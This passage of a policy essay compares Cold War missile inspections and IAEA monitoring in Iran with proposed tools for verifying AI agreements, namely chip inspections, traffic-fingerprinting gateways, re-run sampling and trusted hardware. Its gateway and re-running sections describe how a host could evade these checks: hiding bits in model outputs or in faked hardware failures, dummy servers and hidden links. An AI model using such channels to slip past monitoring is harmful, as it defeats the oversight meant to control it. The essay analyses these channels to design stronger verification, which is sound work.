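3. They could measure a missile's canister and take an image of what was inside. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres, so 20 centimetres separated a banned missile from a legal one.
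4. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and look inside it. The missile stayed in the canister, and Soviet escorts watched.

The inspectors counted the large missiles that left the Votkinsk plant and recorded their measurements in a monthly report, which both sides signed. They learned how many SS-25s the plant shipped, but nothing about its assembly lines and very little about the missile itself. Watching the gate would not catch missiles taken out another way, so they also patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter in pairs, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes.

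If 80 missiles left in a year and ten of them were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would find at least one of the ten about two times in three. But a single disguised SS-20 would escape detection 90% of the time, so the Americans also wanted to image every missile.

The imaging system, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors asked to scan a railcar on 1 March 1990, and Soviet officials refused because they had not yet agreed that the system was ready. The railcar stayed in a building under American observation for eight days. On 9 March the Soviet side opened the missile canister for the inspectors but took the railcar away without a scan, and two more missiles left unscanned the same day. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries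 spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month, CargoScan was running under new procedures.

Reciprocity probably helped to settle this, since the Soviet Union had its own inspectors in Utah and the Americans could have obstructed them in the same way. The inspectors could also answer the same question by opening canisters. The arrangement lasted, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) later kept up to 30 monitors at Votkinsk under another treaty, START.

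### Seals, cameras and managed access

The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for one kind of object at one plant, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, have to track material that moves between buildings and changes form. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material at agreed points in each plant, and between visits they leave seals on containers and cameras in rooms. A broken seal shows that someone opened a container, and the recordings show whether anyone moved it. If the seals and recordings are intact, the inspectors have continuity of knowledge and don't need to measure everything again.

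To answer some questions, inspectors must enter places full of unrelated secrets. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment, clear away papers, switch off screens or admit inspectors to only a few rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. The host must still let them settle the agreed question, so if it hides something relevant, it has to offer another way to get the answer. At a military computing centre, for instance, the host could cover the labels on the racks but let inspectors count the chips and follow the network cables.

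The Chemical Weapons Convention combines managed access with a strong right of entry. A member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no state has ever used this right. A challenge amounts to a public accusation. If the inspection finds nothing, the state that demanded it has embarrassed itself and shown its rival which sites it suspects.

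### How the IAEA lost track in Iran

Under a 2015 agreement with the major powers, Iran let the IAEA monitor more than its ordinary safeguards agreement required, including the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying these extra measures. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the compromise that followed. The cameras kept running and the IAEA serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The IAEA would get them only if Iran returned to its commitments.

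The seals could show whether anyone had tampered with the recordings, but Iran could still withhold the recordings. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran allowed replacement cameras there in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that nobody had made parts in the meantime. On 8 June 2022 Iran announced that the extra equipment, including 27 cameras, had to be removed. Inspectors began taking the cameras down the next day.

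The IAEA thought it might still be able to reconstruct events if the cameras were back within three or four weeks. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that a longer gap would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to restore the 2015 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. The cameras did not return in time. According to Iran International, the IAEA has since reported losing continuity of knowledge over centrifuge and heavy-water production going back to 2021.

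Ordinary safeguards inspections continued for a few more years, so inspectors could at least keep track of the uranium. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Iran's stockpile at the time included 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, according to a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In September 2026, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the enriched uranium more than a year earlier, The Jerusalem Post reported.

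According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. As of November 2026, the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Iran had less to lose by obstructing inspectors than the Soviet Union did, because it had no inspectors of its own in a rival's plants. Gaps in monitoring Iran were also harder to make up for. If the Americans had missed a week at Votkinsk, a few missiles might have left the plant without their knowledge. Centrifuge parts are small and easy to hide, so after a gap of months the IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran might have.

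### An information barrier for warheads

Inspectors sometimes need to measure the secret object itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that experts developed for the INF Treaty to distinguish Soviet SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by the neutrons coming from their warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so a fairly crude measurement was enough.

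A precise measurement of a warhead could reveal how it works, which no nuclear state would allow. An information barrier solves this problem by putting the detector and a simple computer in a closed box that releases only an agreed result. Britain and Norway built a prototype together. It measured the gamma rays from a container, calculated whether they came from weapons-grade plutonium, and turned on a green or red light without showing anyone the measurement.

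Both the host and the inspectors have to trust the box that measures the warhead. The host may fear that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors may fear that it shows a green light whatever it measures. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. They can't take apart a box that has already measured a real warhead, because it might contain traces of the secret data. Even a correct green light only shows that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium, so inspectors need other evidence that the plutonium is in a warhead.

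### Why AI is harder to inspect

At Votkinsk, the banned missile weighed tens of tonnes and had a known length. An AI model is a file, and even a large one fits on a pocket-sized drive. Every copy works as well as the original. A state can let inspectors watch it delete a model, but it can't prove that no copies remain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that AI chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of a trained model's weights. It also draws from the INF Treaty the lesson that inspectors need some technical feature that separates permitted systems from restricted ones.

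Most AI has no physical feature that shows whether its use is civilian or military. The same chips can run a hospital's chatbot and a military's targeting system, and the same model can summarise shipping reports and later rank targets without any change to the hardware. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and that no comparable method exists for detecting in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

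Military use may also need very little hardware. Suppose a military asks a model to assess 1,000 possible targets a day, and the model writes 100,000 tokens about each. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes in one estimate that a chip can produce 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a single chip could write the 100 million tokens in about 14 hours. A large model needs several chips to fit in memory, but one eight-chip server might be enough.

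Inspectors are very unlikely to find one server, and even a strict treaty might not cover it. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China stop all large training runs, but it would still allow up to 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip) or their equivalent outside monitored facilities.

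### Four proposed tools

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four parts. A state has to show that it carried out its declared computing work as described, that the models and data involved meet the agreed rules, that its known data centres did no other work, and that it has no hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to evade, so the whole arrangement is only as reliable as its weakest part. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months.

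Most proposals rely on some combination of four tools:

| Tool | Input | Output | What stays secret | How it can fail | Has anyone built it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site checks | List of chips, serial numbers, power readings | Whether the declared chips are present and running | What the chips compute | Dummy servers; chips elsewhere | Yes, for export controls |
| Traffic gateway | All data entering and leaving the site | Hashes and the times they arrived | The data | A hidden link; messages concealed in ordinary traffic | No, only a design and a software simulation |
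| Re-running work | A random sample of declared work | Match or no match | Models, code and data | Work missing from the declaration; leaks from the facility | Only parts of the method |
| Trusted hardware | The software and model loaded on a chip | A short signed statement | The model's weights and the prompts | Hidden flaws in the chip; the host stops using it | Basic versions, but none that rivals could both trust |

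#### On-site checks

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give human inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at declared sites until trusted hardware was ready to take over some of their work. The inspectors would check serial numbers against the declaration, confirm that the machines were running, and watch for chips entering or leaving.

Export controls provide some experience of this kind of verification. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and sometimes sends officials abroad to check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive. It also describes a 2026 case in which smugglers allegedly defeated an inspection. Prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending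 servers to China and replacing them with non-working replicas that carried the original manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the three allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted server nearby. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. For a one-off check, inspectors could ask the owner to send back a few chips at short notice.

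These methods show where the chips are but very little about what they do. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to the simplest check on use, which compares a buyer's declared purpose with its line of business. Power meters help somewhat, because chips use more electricity when they are working hard. But if inspectors can estimate the work of 10,000 chips only to within 2%, the work of 200 chips could go unnoticed, 25 times as many as the targeting server would need.

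#### A gateway that fingerprints traffic

A gateway applies the method used at Votkinsk to network cables. The host declares a data centre and routes every outside connection through the gateway, and inspectors check the building for other connections. The design by Cankaya and colleagues then works as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites technical details in each packet of data, such as port numbers, that the host could use to hide a message. It uses random numbers to which both sides contribute, so neither side can choose them.
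2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to send signals through their timing.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends the inspectors only these hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the host a copy of everything on that line, so the host can see that nothing else is leaving.
4. The host stores the contents. The inspectors can later select some of the hashes, and the host then has to produce the matching data in a secure facility that tests it without showing it to them.

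The design's main attraction is that neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, since each can watch the other's components through the splitters. This matters because rivals would find it very hard to agree on a single chip that both trusted.

Step 4 has the same weakness as the sealed recordings in Iran. If the host refuses to produce the data, the inspectors have only the hashes. They would still know that it had refused and which hours of data it had withheld.

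The host may also be able to smuggle information out in an AI model's answers. Because these vary slightly, the host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing between acceptable ones. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

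A much smaller leak would still be serious for a military system. A host could encode information in faked hardware failures, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate would carry about 1,000 bits a day. The coordinates of any place on Earth, to within about ten metres, take 43 bits, so a host could send more than 20 target locations a day this way. The gateway would be poor at stopping short military messages, though it would be reasonably good at stopping someone from sending out a stolen or secretly trained model once answers were repeatable.

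Even the number of hashes can reveal information. If it triples one night, the rival may guess that an attack is coming. The host could avoid this by sending one combined hash a day, regardless of traffic, but the inspectors would then know only roughly when anything happened.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second. A typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. They cite existing equipment that handles that speed and think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

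#### Re-running a sample of the work

Hashes can't show whether a host described its computing work truthfully. Inspectors can check this by having another computer repeat the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the host supplies enough information to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Ideally, the data centre reports only whether the results match the declaration.

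The host would divide its work into batches and record the model, inputs, outputs and settings for each. It would send the inspectors a hash of every record before anyone knew which batches would be checked. The two sides would then draw a sample of batches together, and the trusted facility would rerun them.

Suppose the host declares 100,000 batches in a month and has lied about 1,000 of them, or 1%. If the facility re-runs 500 batches chosen at random, or 0.5% of the work, the chance that all 500 were declared truthfully is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The check therefore has about a 99% chance of finding at least one false declaration.

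The result depends heavily on the 1% rate. If the host has lied about only ten of the 100,000 batches, the same sample has about a 5% chance of catching a lie. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect a rate of 0.1% with 96% probability, so catching rarer lies takes many more checks. As with a log, the sample can't include work that the host left out, so the inspectors would also need the gateway and the power meters.

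An honest host could also fail the test, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways and a repeated calculation may not match exactly. If one honest batch in 1,000 fails to match, a sample of 500 has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Between rivals, a false alarm could start a crisis, so the agreement should require the facility to repeat a failed batch on the same type of chip with the same settings before anyone makes an accusation. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that makes a leading model's calculations exactly repeatable, which may greatly reduce this problem.

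The trusted facility is harder. It would receive models, prompts and data that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says could be "akin to the location of nuclear weapons" in sensitivity. The host would worry that the facility might leak them, and the inspectors that it would report a match whatever it received. The two sides might agree on a small building at the host's site that both guard, with no outside connection except a line for the results, but nobody has built one.

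A match also doesn't show that the request was allowed. If the host declares that a model received a certain prompt and gave a certain answer, re-running the model confirms only that exchange, and the prompt could still be a request to rank targets. The facility could run an agreed classifier over the sample and release only the number of forbidden requests, which would be an information barrier for AI. Like a supplier's safety stack, the classifier would mostly catch undisguised violations.

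#### Trusted hardware

Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they have loaded. Each of these chips contains a secret key that its owner can't read. When the chip starts, it hashes the software and the model and uses the key to sign a statement such as "this chip loaded the model with hash X and the filter with hash Y". An inspector can check the signature without seeing the model, its prompts or its answers.

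This would be the most convenient of the four tools, because it could work continuously without anyone in the building. Baker and colleagues think it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But a Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a statement signed with a key that an American company put in the chip, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. Nobody can repair a malicious circuit once the chip is in use. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

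*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that similar devices might one day go into drones and other military systems, so that a drone could prove it was running the agreed software. The paper acknowledges a major limitation, that a state could stop verification and break its commitments at any moment, but argues that the arrangement might still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. That is plausible in peacetime, but in the hours before a war a state would probably switch the devices off, and its rival would learn only that something was wrong.

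### What a rival could and could not verify

With all four tools working, inspectors could establish a good deal about a declared site:

| Claim | Could inspectors verify it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site used about as much computing power as declared | Yes, within a margin of error | Chip counts, power readings, re-run work |
| The site ran the model that both sides had tested | Yes, for the chips and batches they checked | Hashes of the weights; matching results |
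| A particular safeguard was switched on | Yes, if it is software | Signed statements; re-running the safeguard |
| Nobody used the answers to choose targets | No | The decision happens outside the system |
| The state has no aggressive intentions | No | None that hardware can provide |
| No other site does the same work | Not for small sites | Intelligence, whistleblowers, challenge inspections |

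The third claim is probably the most useful for military AI. Suppose two states agree that no AI system at their declared command centres may pass on a strike order without an officer's approval. Trusted hardware could sign a statement that the software requiring approval was running. It could not show that the officer had read anything before approving the order, or that the next room didn't contain a second system without the approval step. Inspectors could at least check the next room under managed access.

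Inspections cannot verify intent, partly because it can change afterwards. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a government's aims can shift when its personnel change, or when it gains a degree of power nobody in it has ever had. A rival might therefore believe the current government is sincere and still not feel safe.

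States would depend mainly on people for information about undeclared sites. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including whistleblower programmes, interviews and full-time auditors at the organisations most likely to break the rules. There is a precedent in the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which seems essential if the secret belongs to a military.

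These methods work best against large projects, in which hundreds of people know enough to be worried. Baker and colleagues doubt that the methods would reliably detect small deployments, because few people would need to know about them and their power use could fall within the margin of error of power readings. Research can be just as hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

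### The sceptics

Some researchers doubt that states will ever verify military AI in this way. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating usually also reveals information that can help an enemy, such as which weapons a state does have. States therefore tend to reject effective inspections, and ineffective ones aren't worth having. AI makes this trade-off worse because it is hard to tell military from civilian uses without looking closely at both. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

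Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory with a long history in nuclear verification, reach a similar view. They think arms control is not ready for military AI and that the risks still lack clear definitions. They add that AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Even established nuclear arms control is in poor condition, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

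Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because they found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. They think states could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI, but expect that states could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until those methods improve substantially. Scher and colleagues, who favor a treaty more strongly than most, concede that the political will for one doesn't yet exist.

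The two sides mostly have different activities in mind, so they disagree less than it appears. Hashes and information barriers ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and training a leading model takes thousands of chips that are expensive and hard to hide. An agreement about large training runs could therefore work if someone built and tested the tools. For targeting, surveillance and other military uses, the sceptics have the much stronger case, because the hardware is too small to find and even a perfect record of the computing would not show what a rival most wants to know.

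Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states may have to start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. A joint trial of the tools would be one such measure and wouldn't require access to anything secret. Britain and Norway practised warhead inspections on a mock weapon that contained no plutonium. Two rivals could similarly practise on a civilian data centre running a published model, with each side in turn trying to cheat while the other tries to catch it.
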